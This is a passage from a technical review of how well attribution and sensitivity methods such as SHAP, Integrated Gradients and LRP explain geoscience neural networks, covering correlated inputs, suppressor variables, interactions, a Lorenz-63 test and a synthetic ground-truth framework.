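With ρ = 0.98, that is 99%, about the same as the network's accuracy in the first temperature benchmark. A network can therefore reach 99% while half the credit for its predictions belongs to a patch that the known function ignores.

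Statisticians call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy but different internal relationships a Rashomon set. Krell and colleagues cite a warning from Flora's team that an explanation that holds for only one member of the set can help debug that model but may mislead scientists about the real world.

Correlated inputs can also cause problems for attribution methods such as SHAP and Occlusion-1, which change some inputs but not their neighbours and so create input maps unlike any in the training data. At (1, 0), for example, the three functions above return different values: 2, 1 and 3. An attribution map that differs from the true one could therefore result from what the network learned, a fault in the method, or both.

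### A benchmark with adjustable correlations

The 2025 benchmark by Krell and colleagues was designed to separate these explanations. It uses the same kind of additive function as the first temperature benchmark. The researchers started from the correlations in observed monthly temperatures and strengthened them in nine steps. At each step, a correlation r between two points became

(1 − w) · r + w

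with w rising from 0.1 at the first step to 0.9 at the last. Each step builds on the one before. According to this formula, two points that were originally uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.10 after one step, 0.50 after three, 0.94 after six and 0.9996 after nine. By then, each map has almost the same temperature everywhere. Negative correlations shrink before they turn positive (−0.4 first becomes −0.26), so the researchers checked that the correlations still grew overall in absolute size.

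For each of the nine strengths, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million maps. On each of these 36 datasets, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then explained each network's predictions for 100 training maps and 100 validation maps with Gradient, Input×Gradient and a version of SHAP that samples combinations of inputs. SHAP gave different results each time they ran it with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations of the network per map, so they used 10,000.

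The researchers calculated the pattern correlation of each attribution map with the true attribution, and with the maps from the other networks for the same input. One weakness of the design is that each correlation strength has its own randomly generated known function, so a difference in results between two strengths may partly reflect the different functions.

### Similar averages but a wider spread

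With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlations did not lower the average agreement with the true attribution. Average agreement rose at first, and the researchers suspect that smoother maps made the task easier to learn. But agreement became much more variable, with some attribution maps matching the truth very well and others poorly. This variability rose sharply at the sixth correlation strength.

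More training data raised the average agreement between the attributions and the truth, and narrowed the spread. With a million maps, the attributions matched the truth closely at every correlation strength. But scientists rarely have that much data, and the smallest dataset is the closest in size to a real observational record. Input×Gradient and SHAP gave very similar results throughout, and both came much closer to the truth than Gradient.

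The more the ten networks' maps agreed with each other, the closer they were to the truth, and the relationship was roughly linear. Scientists who don't know the true attribution for their own data could therefore train several networks and compare the maps. Disagreement would be a clear warning, but maps can also agree and still be wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, training changes both weights of a linear model by the same amount, so every model that starts with weights near zero will end up close to x₁ + x₂. All the maps will then show (1, 1), although the true attribution is (2, 0). Krell and colleagues say that the relationship still needs testing on other data and network types.

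### Different functions or faulty methods

Krell and colleagues conclude that the spread comes largely from networks learning different functions. Their first evidence comes from two faithfulness tests. The first test sets 50 random grid points to zero, records the change in the prediction, and repeats this 30 times. It then correlates these changes with the summed attributions of the altered points. The second changes one grid point at a time to each of five typical values. If correlated inputs made the methods less accurate, the scores should have fallen as the correlations grew. Instead, they rose slightly at first and then changed little. Sparseness did fall, so the attributions were distributed over more grid points.

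They also applied SHAP to square blocks of grid points, treating each block as one input, and compared the results with the summed SHAP values of the individual points. Both agreed with the ground truth almost equally well. The researchers reason that the two sets of results would have differed if correlations had distorted the values for individual points.

However, the block comparison mainly shows that the trained networks were close to additive, which made its result almost inevitable. In an additive function, a block's contribution always equals the sum of its points' contributions, no matter how strongly the inputs are correlated. The faithfulness tests are also limited because, like SHAP, they alter grid points without adjusting the neighbours, so unrealistic maps could affect both the test and the method.

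The conclusion is still plausible for these networks, since attribution methods have little room for error when a function is nearly additive. The researchers acknowledge that it may depend on the additive formula and the type of network. A more direct test would be to give all ten networks maps with independent temperatures at every point. The networks would still make the same predictions only if they had learned the same function.

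### Why the first benchmark stopped near 0.8

In the first temperature benchmark, the best methods had an average pattern correlation of about 0.8, although the network explained 99% of the variance in the output. For their circles and squares, Mamalakis and colleagues assumed that deviations from the truth would come mostly from the methods rather than from poor training. For the ocean temperatures, poor training is more likely to be the main source, because Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 are exact for an additive formula.

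A rough calculation shows why correlated inputs are the likely cause. Let q be the variance of the errors in the attributions, divided by the variance of the true attributions. If the errors are unrelated to the truth, the pattern correlation is about

r = 1 / √(1 + q)

If the inputs were independent, errors at different grid points would not systematically cancel, so q would roughly equal the unexplained share of the output's variance. That share was 0.01, which gives r = 0.995. A score of 0.8 requires q = 0.56, so the relative errors in the individual contributions were far larger than the relative error in their total.

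When inputs are correlated, a network can overestimate one point's contribution and underestimate its neighbour's with almost no loss of accuracy in its prediction. The true contributions of neighbouring points, however, tend to have the same sign and reinforce each other, so the output varies more than it would if the points were independent.

The 2025 results only partly support this explanation. If correlation alone set the limit, stronger correlations should have lowered the scores even with a million maps. They did not, so the amount of data clearly matters too. Krell and colleagues describe the agreement in that case as near-perfect, but elsewhere they say it remained imperfect even as R² approached 1, and they think correlated inputs contributed.

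Their study cannot settle the question because even its weakest correlations were stronger overall than the observed ones. Training a network on a million maps with independent temperatures would help. If that network reached an R² of 99% and its attribution maps scored well above 0.8, correlation would explain most of the gap.

### What superpixels repair and what they lose

A superpixel that contains both x₁ and x₂ has an attribution of 2 for all three functions in the first table. Grouping grid points this way removes differences between networks in how attribution is split among neighbouring points.

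Krell and colleagues tested blocks from 1 by 1 to 8 by 8 grid points, using four of the ten networks. Agreement with the truth rose substantially when the block size increased from 1 by 1 to 2 by 2, and the gain tended to be larger for strongly correlated data. They infer that the networks mostly differed in how they used immediate neighbours.

Some of this gain would occur even if the errors did not come from credit shifting between correlated inputs. Suppose a map scores 0.8 and consists of groups of four neighbouring points, with the same true attribution within each group and independent errors at every point. Summing each group reduces q from 0.56 to 0.14 and raises the score to 0.94.

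Grouping grid points into superpixels loses spatial detail. On this grid, even a block of 2 by 2 points covers 20° of latitude and 22.5° of longitude, or about 2,200 by 2,500 km at the equator. Blocks of 8 by 8 leave at most 12 superpixels for the whole globe. Opposite contributions within a block also cancel, so a superpixel with contributions of 4 and −4 looks irrelevant.

Grouping helps only when the correlated points are in the same group. If x₁ and x₂ fall in different blocks, the ambiguity remains. Distant parts of the ocean can also warm together, and compact blocks cannot group them. Researchers can instead group points by how strongly they correlate, but the results may then depend on the threshold they choose.

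### The same fog model with different groups

Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example of this dependence in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*. They studied FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts fog 24 hours ahead at an airport on the Texas coast. Its input is 384 maps of 32 by 32 grid points each, or 393,216 numbers in total. The maps fall into five groups of related quantities, such as winds at different heights.

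The team mainly measured how important inputs were to the model as a whole, not how much they contributed to single forecasts. They shuffled a feature's values among the 2,229 test cases and recorded the drop in forecast skill. They did this for superpixels within each map, for whole maps, and for the five groups, then summed the finer results to compare them with the group results.

The fourth group, which contains surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion, was the most important when the results for superpixels or maps were added up, but the least important when whole groups were shuffled. The third group, temperature and humidity at different heights, had almost no importance in the superpixel test but substantial importance as a group.

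The result for the third group has a meteorological explanation. Fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height. Detecting an inversion requires temperatures at more than one height, so shuffling a small patch of one map leaves most of the useful pattern intact, but shuffling the whole group destroys it.

Skill scores can add to the effect. Suppose a model's forecast is the average of 100 nearly identical pixels, and squared error measures its skill. Shuffling one pixel changes the forecast by about 1/100 as much as shuffling all of them together, so it adds only about 1/10,000 as much squared error. The importance scores of the 100 pixels then add up to about 1% of the group's importance. Contributions to an additive function do not shrink in this way, which helps explain why grouping before or after SHAP made no difference in the 2025 benchmark.

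In the fog study, Krell and colleagues argue that each grouping measures something different. The superpixel test measures the harm from losing one patch when everything around it is still available, while the group test measures the harm from losing a whole type of information. They recommend using several groupings, because a feature that loses importance as the pieces get smaller is probably part of a large-scale pattern. Someone who saw only the superpixel results might remove the third group to simplify FogNet, but an earlier study showed that every group contributes to its performance.

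The true importance of each group is unknown, and the ranking also depends on the method. When the researchers retrained the network leaving out one group at a time, the groups appeared nearly equal in importance, probably because the new networks learned to use other information. SHAP values for the same five groups showed that when the network forecast fog, the fourth group pushed it most strongly towards that forecast. So that group's last place in the shuffling test does not mean that the network made little use of it. Three repeats of the superpixel analysis, each taking 80 hours, also put the importance in very different places within the maps, although the totals for each map were fairly consistent.

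### Inputs that only cancel noise

Correlation can also make an input useful even when it is unrelated to the quantity being predicted. In the earlier PatternAttribution example, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and the network recovers the signal s by computing x₁ − x₂. Here x₁ could be a satellite measurement of the sea surface through haze, and x₂ a measurement of the haze alone. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. If s and d are independent and have equal variance, x₂ alone explains none of the variance in s, x₁ alone explains half, and the two together explain all of it.

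Suppose s = 1 and d = 3, so x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Occlusion-1 all attribute 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. If d were 100, they would attribute 101 and −100. The size of the suppressor's attribution grows with the noise and has no upper limit. With d = 3, PatternAttribution gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) treats credit to a suppressor as an error. It defines an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model is supposed to predict, or if the designers of the data created such a link.

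Their benchmark consists of 64-by-64-pixel images, each containing one or two shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris. In the simplest of the four tasks, a model has to distinguish a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner. In another, the shapes move and rotate. The background is either independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph. Each combination of task and background has 40,000 images.

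Smoothing the noise turns pixels just outside the shape into suppressors. Their noise is nearly the same as that of neighboring pixels inside the shape, so a model can subtract one from the other to cancel much of the noise and detect the shape more easily. The accuracy figures suggest that the models did this. On the simplest task, logistic regression classified 90% of the images correctly with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images.

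Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One of their scores is the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the shapes. On this measure, the attributions of 4 and −3 in the haze example would score 4/7, or 0.57, and PatternAttribution's 1 and 0 would score a perfect 1.

The methods usually scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. No method was best overall. PatternAttribution and PatternNet did well on the simplest task but less well on most of the nonlinear ones. A simple edge detector, which ignores the model, beat nearly all the methods on two tasks with smoothed noise. Models with similar accuracy produced very different attribution maps.

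The researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the models classified at least 80% of the images correctly, so the comparison between backgrounds is not fully controlled. For the moving shapes, where the drop was clearest, the signal setting was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. Some of the drop may come from the fainter shapes.

### Whether credit to a suppressor is an error

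The first temperature benchmark leads to the opposite conclusion. Mamalakis and colleagues derived the true attribution from the known function alone, regardless of whether each input is statistically associated with the output. By that standard, the correct attribution for x₂ is −3, and a method that returns 0 is wrong.

The argument for this view is that the model does use x₂. If the haze sensor failed and returned zero, the output would jump from 1 to 4. An engineer would need to know about that dependence, and a map that gave x₂ no credit would hide it. Radar reflectivity in Flora and colleagues' hail model is an example from a real weather model.

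Clark and colleagues are more concerned about people who use attribution maps to learn about the world. A scientist who sees a large attribution for the haze may conclude that haze affects sea temperature, and a doctor could similarly misread a medical image. They argue that users often expect a method to identify inputs that are related to the target. They doubt that faithfulness tests can replace this standard, because those tests can give better scores to methods that credit suppressors. A later paper, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), also treats this credit as an error and tests methods for it on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

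The two sides are largely answering different questions. Crediting x₂ correctly describes how the model computed its output, but it misleads someone who wants to know which measurements are related to the sea's temperature. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be too strict and could lead people to reject a method that suits their purpose.

A statistical definition of importance also hides some attribution errors. Suppose a network has learned y = 2x₁ and ignores x₂, a near-copy of x₁. Because x₂ is associated with y, it counts as important under this definition, and a method that wrongly credits it makes no error. On ocean maps, many grid points vary together, so few would count as unimportant and the test would miss most misplaced credit.

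Grouping inputs can remove the disagreement. If x₁ and x₂ form one group, its attribution is 4 − 3 = 1 under one view and 1 + 0 = 1 under the other. But a superpixel contains only neighbouring points, so it can leave out a suppressor that is a different quantity or lies in a distant part of the map.

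## Interacting inputs and the Lorenz-63 test

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In an additive function they never do, so the formula and the baseline together fix every contribution. A short formula with an interaction already has more than one defensible answer:

F = x₁ · x₂²

The output is 12 at (3, 2) and 0 at a baseline of (0, 0). F(3, 0) and F(0, 2) are also 0, so all 12 units come from the combination of the two inputs, and the formula does not determine how to divide them.

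### Two ways to divide a product

Integrated Gradients moves both inputs from zero to their actual values at the same pace. At a fraction α of the way, the inputs are 3α and 2α, the slope for x₁ is (2α)² = 4α², and the slope for x₂ is 2 · 3α · 2α = 12α². The attributions are

x₁: 3 · ∫₀¹ 4α² dα = 4

x₂: 2 · ∫₀¹ 12α² dα = 8

SHAP switches the inputs on one at a time and averages each input's effect over the two possible orders. The first input switched on has no effect and the second raises the output from 0 to 12, so each gets 6. The table also includes three other methods.

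| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| SHAP | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion-1 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Input×Gradient | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Gradient (a sensitivity) | 4 | 12 | |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the general rule that for a product of powers with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, here 1 to 2, while SHAP divides it equally among the inputs involved.

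Both divisions satisfy completeness, and adding three more common requirements does not rule out either one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that both methods are also linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds two more conditions. An input that never affects the output must get zero, and no input may get a negative attribution if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, every method that meets all four conditions is an average over paths along which no input reverses direction. Moving x₁ first gives all 12 units to x₂, while moving x₂ first gives them all to x₁. Weighted averages of these two paths produce every split from (12, 0) to (0, 12), so all of these splits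 are consistent with the four conditions.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer Integrated Gradients here. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2), SHAP credits each input with half of the output. They find this intuitively wrong because the first input supplies 100 of the 101 factors of 2. Integrated Gradients credits the first input with 100/101 of the output.

A defender of SHAP can reply that both inputs are indispensable, because setting either one to zero removes the whole output. Integrated Gradients also depends on how the researcher expresses an input. The force of the wind on the sea grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so a researcher might give a network either the speed or its square. If the second input is u = x₂², the formula becomes x₁ · u, and Integrated Gradients now returns (6, 6) for the same physical state and output. SHAP returns (6, 6) both times because it uses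 only the outputs with each input at its actual value or at zero.

The two methods can disagree even more. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. This function could describe a crop whose growth depends on whichever is scarcer, water or nitrogen. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the path, while SHAP gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

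Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Gradients is the only method for smooth functions that is linear, behaves continuously as a polynomial approximation improves, and splits the credit for a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. This does not settle how to split the credit, because the last condition is the rule in dispute.

### Keeping the joint effect separate

Researchers can avoid dividing an interaction by reporting it as a term of its own. For two inputs, the joint term is

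F(x₁, x₂) − F(x₁, x′₂) − F(x′₁, x₂) + F(x′₁, x′₂)

For example, if F = x₁ + x₁x₂², then at (3, 2) with a zero baseline, x₁ has a term of 3, x₂ has no term of its own, and the two have a joint term of 12. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under modest conditions, this decomposition is the only complete account of the interactions. SHAP divides each joint term equally among the inputs involved.

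The drawback is that there are too many terms to read as a map. The 458 ocean points of the temperature benchmark form 104,653 pairs, as well as triples and larger groups.

The joint term also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the function x₁ · x₂² rises by 11 between the baseline and the input (3, 2). Of this, 2 comes from changing x₁ alone, 3 from changing x₂ alone and 6 from changing both together. SHAP gives (5, 6) and Integrated Gradients gives about (4.67, 6.33). These are much closer than before because a baseline nearer the input leaves a smaller joint term to divide.

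To derive a true attribution from the formula when inputs interact, the benchmark's designer has to choose a rule for dividing their joint effects. That choice favours the methods that use the same rule.

### The Lorenz-63 forecast

Higgs and colleagues responded to this problem in their August 2026 preprint by building three reference answers instead of one. They used Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a highly simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

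dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The inputs interact through the products xz and xy. The system is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state can grow into large ones. Its states trace a butterfly shape when plotted in three dimensions, and the system circles one wing, or lobe, for a while before crossing to the other.

The team trained a network to take the three variables at one moment and predict all three 0.25 time units later. It has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons. The data came from a simulation of 2,000 time units in steps of 0.01, with the last fifth reserved for testing. On these test data, the network reached an R² of 0.9999, with a typical error of 0.67% on a normalised scale.

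Each explanation of this network has nine numbers, one for each input-output pair. The team compared the methods at 500 states from a separate simulation.

### Three references from the physics

All three references come from the tangent-linear model, which gives the exact slopes of the physical forecast with respect to the starting state. It follows a tiny disturbance (δx, δy, δz) along the simulated trajectory:

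dδx/dt = 10(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (28 − z)δx − xδz − δy

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz

If the disturbance starts as (1, 0, 0), its value after 0.25 time units gives the slopes of the three outputs with respect to x. Two more runs, starting from (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), give the slopes for y and z. The nine slopes form a table J, where Jₒᵢ is the slope of output o with respect to input i. This calculation does not use the trained network.

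Higgs and colleagues then put the physical slopes into the formulas of three attribution and sensitivity methods.

| Family | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | Jₒᵢ |
| Attribution with a fixed, hidden baseline | Input×Gradient, LRP-ε, LRP-γ, LRP-α1β0 | xᵢ · Jₒᵢ |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients, exact SHAP | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of Jₒᵢ on the line from x′ to x |

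For the third family the baseline was the system's mean state. With only three inputs, the researchers could calculate SHAP exactly.

The difference between the families is easiest to see near the centre of the butterfly, where x and y are close to zero. A small change in x or y there can decide which lobe the system goes to next, so Gradient gives them its highest values. Input×Gradient gives them low values there because it multiplies their gradients by inputs near zero. Gradient is therefore the more useful of the two for choosing where to take an extra measurement.

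### How the methods grouped

When Higgs and colleagues correlated the signed values of all the methods and references, they found three groups that matched the table. The sensitivity group was almost uncorrelated with the hidden-baseline group, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When they removed the signs, the correlations between these two groups rose to as much as 0.35. Discarding signs can therefore make different kinds of explanation look more alike than they are.

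They also scored each method against each reference on sign agreement and magnitude correlation. Sign agreement is the share of values whose sign matches the reference, leaving out the smallest quarter of reference values. Magnitude correlation compares the absolute values over all states.

| Score | Matching reference | Reference from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
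| Magnitude correlation, without LRP-α1β0 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

Higgs and colleagues attribute the fairly high sign agreement between families to the physical slopes that all the references share. That is only part of the explanation, because multiplying a slope by a negative input reverses its sign. In the system's original units, x and y are negative about half the time and z is positive throughout the attractor. A slope and its state-weighted version should therefore have the same sign for all z values and about half the x and y values, or about two-thirds overall. Since random signs would agree half the time, a score of 0.65 is weak evidence of a shared answer.

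The hidden-baseline group was less uniform than the others. Input×Gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with both LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with LRP-α1β0. All of these methods explained the same network, so the network's errors cannot cause the gap. The team used the α1β0 rule, which drops negative contributions, only in the second-to-last layer and LRP-ε in the rest, so changing the rule in one layer was enough to make the explanations differ this much. Higgs and colleagues advise against such rules whenever the sign of a prediction matters.

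Integrated Gradients and SHAP agreed closely even though the variables interact, probably because the interactions in the Lorenz equations are simple. The two methods give identical attributions, with any baseline, for every function with no terms above the second degree, and the equations contain nothing more complicated than the products xz and xy. Higher-degree terms like x₁ · x₂² arise only as the effects compound over the forecast, and 0.25 time units may be too short for them to matter much. Close agreement on this system therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement on systems with stronger interactions.

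### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

The explanations matched the physics least on the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. The reason involves anisotropy. Over 0.25 time units, the system turns a small ball of starting states around a point into an ellipsoid, and the anisotropy is the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest.

In the corridor between the lobes, the ellipsoid is long and thin. Almost identical starting states can end up far apart, so a network can forecast well there only if it has learned the main direction of stretching, and hence the largest slopes. On the lobes, nearby states stay close. A network can get the slopes wrong there and still forecast with little error, so training on forecast errors does little to correct the slopes.

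The researchers measured the mismatch at each state as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the explanation's nine numbers and the reference's nine. The mismatch is 0 when the two sets have the same proportions. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. But the network's forecast error rose with anisotropy, with a rank correlation of 0.23 over 3,000 states, so better forecasts in the corridor can't be the reason the slopes are better there.

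However, a correlation of 0.23 is weak, and Higgs and colleagues relate each kind of error to anisotropy without reporting how the two errors correlate with each other. If anisotropy were the only link between them, that correlation would be only about −0.1 to −0.2. Their data show a contrast between the lobes and the corridor, but not that a better forecast usually comes with a worse explanation.

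The cosine score probably exaggerates the contrast as well. The Lorenz equations shrink every small volume to about 3% of its size in 0.25 time units, so a ball that stretches a long way in one direction must be squeezed hard in the others. High anisotropy therefore tends to go with large slopes, and an error that is small compared with the slopes barely changes the cosine. If the network's slopes are off by 0.3 at right angles to the true ones, the mismatch is 0.0018 when the true slopes have a combined length of 5, but 0.042, more than 20 times as large, when their length is 1. A network whose slopes were equally inaccurate everywhere would show much the same trend.

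Despite this objection, the test still shows that an R² of 0.9999 does not guarantee accurate slopes, even with data from a long simulation and only three inputs. Reporting the slope errors alongside the cosine would show how much less accurate the slopes are in the lobes.

### What a match can prove

Some of the scores measure the network's errors, not the usefulness of the methods, because the references use the methods' own formulas. Gradient computes the network's slopes exactly, and its reference is the physical slopes, so any mismatch must come from the network. The same is true of Input×Gradient, because the method and its reference multiply the slopes by the same input, and of Integrated Gradients, apart from small numerical errors. With a perfect network, all three methods would match their references whether or not their formulas were useful.

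Higgs and colleagues acknowledge this borrowing. They describe each reference as a truth only for its own family, and stress that the calculation is independent of the network. That independence makes the references good tests of what the network has learned, but it cannot show that dividing a joint effect along a straight path is right.

For SHAP and LRP, a mismatch can come from either the network or the method. SHAP is at a particular disadvantage because its reference follows the formula for Integrated Gradients. For x₁ · x₂², that reference would be (4, 8), and SHAP's attribution of (6, 6) would count as an error. A fairer reference would have taken little computation, because with three variables SHAP needs only eight runs of the Lorenz equations for each state and baseline.

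The system also never visits the mean state used as the baseline. The equations still hold there, but the network was trained on no examples of it, so some of the mismatch for Integrated Gradients may come from the network extrapolating to states that never occur.

Lorenz-63 has only three variables, so the scores are coarse. A method that picked an input at random would find the most important one a third of the time, and a rank correlation between two orderings of three inputs can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The inputs also don't form a map, so the experiment cannot test whether a method assigns credit to the right place among hundreds of neighbouring points. Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case.

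Full-scale weather models that have an adjoint allow part of the test, although an adjoint only approximates the slopes of the true atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons with AI models, both limited to slopes. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues found that the storm's strengthening depended on the same narrow band of moisture in an AI model and a conventional one. Tian and colleagues, however, found that the moisture slopes in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, were about ten times too large and lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts. A sensitivity map from GraphCast would therefore be a poor guide to the atmosphere, even though it described the model accurately.

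### Defining truth by intervention

A framework called SAIG, short for Synthetic Artificial Intelligence Ground Truth, takes its reference from the trained network instead of from a formula or from physics. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, change one part of the input and define that part's true importance as the change in the model's output:

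gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with part j changed)

This avoids the main weakness of earlier synthetic benchmarks, which required the model to have learned the right formula. If the model relies on an absurd cue, the true importance will reflect that. The framework also works with inaccurate models, such as the team's time-series classifier, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.63.

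Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started with FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails, wings and bodies. The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image with a wing removed is not unlike anything in the training data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes. They also turned each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from the centre at each step along its outline.

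Their third dataset is a table with three inputs between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The network has to decide whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Here the intervention lowers one input by a single step. The next table gives the similarity scores, which add up the overlap between an explanation and the true importance. A perfect match scores 1, and a dash means the researchers did not test the method on those data.

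| Method | Images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations, and T-SHAP does this for stretches of a time series. RISE hides random portions of the input and records how the output changes. LORE learns simple decision rules from inputs similar to the one it explains.

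Gradient's score in the table is nearly perfect because of how the ground truth was defined. Lowering an input by 0.01 and recording the change in the output gives the slope multiplied by 0.01. The ground truth is therefore a sensitivity, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call it a contribution. Gradient scored about zero in the temperature benchmark, where the ground truth was an actual attribution.

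The definition gives odd results where the output is flat. When all three inputs are 1, the sum is 0.875, well above the threshold of 0.6. Lowering any one input by a single step should hardly change a well-trained network's answer, so by this definition all three have almost no importance, even though together they are entirely responsible for the answer being yes.

For birds and time series, the intervention removes a complete part, as Occlusion-1 does with single inputs. The framework therefore contains two definitions of truth, and they can reverse a ranking. If we apply both to x₁ · x₂² at (3, 2), and rescale every explanation to add up to 1, the similarity scores are:

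| Intervention | True shares of x₁ and x₂ | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower each input slightly | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Set each input to zero | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The ranking of methods also depends on the score. On the bird images, the similarity scores of the top methods differ by far less than their spread from image to image, which is about 0.4, and LIME ranks last. On a second score, which tests whether a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME leads with 0.93, while Gradient and Integrated Gradients are at the chance level of about 0.5. LIME and KernelSHAP do well on this score because they first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, an easier task than finding which part of the bird mattered.

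Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take RISE's lead on the time series as a sign that methods based on altering the input suit such data. But they tested no gradient-based method there, so the experiment cannot show whether those methods would do worse. RISE may also have had an advantage because, like the reference, it hides part of the input and records the output. KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 is probably due to how they ran it, treating up to 1,251 time steps as separate inputs.

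Redundant information causes problems here, as it does in deletion tests. If a network can recognise a certain bird by either its beak or its tail, removing only one changes nothing, so by this standard both have a true importance of zero. SHAP would give each half the credit, which would count as an error.
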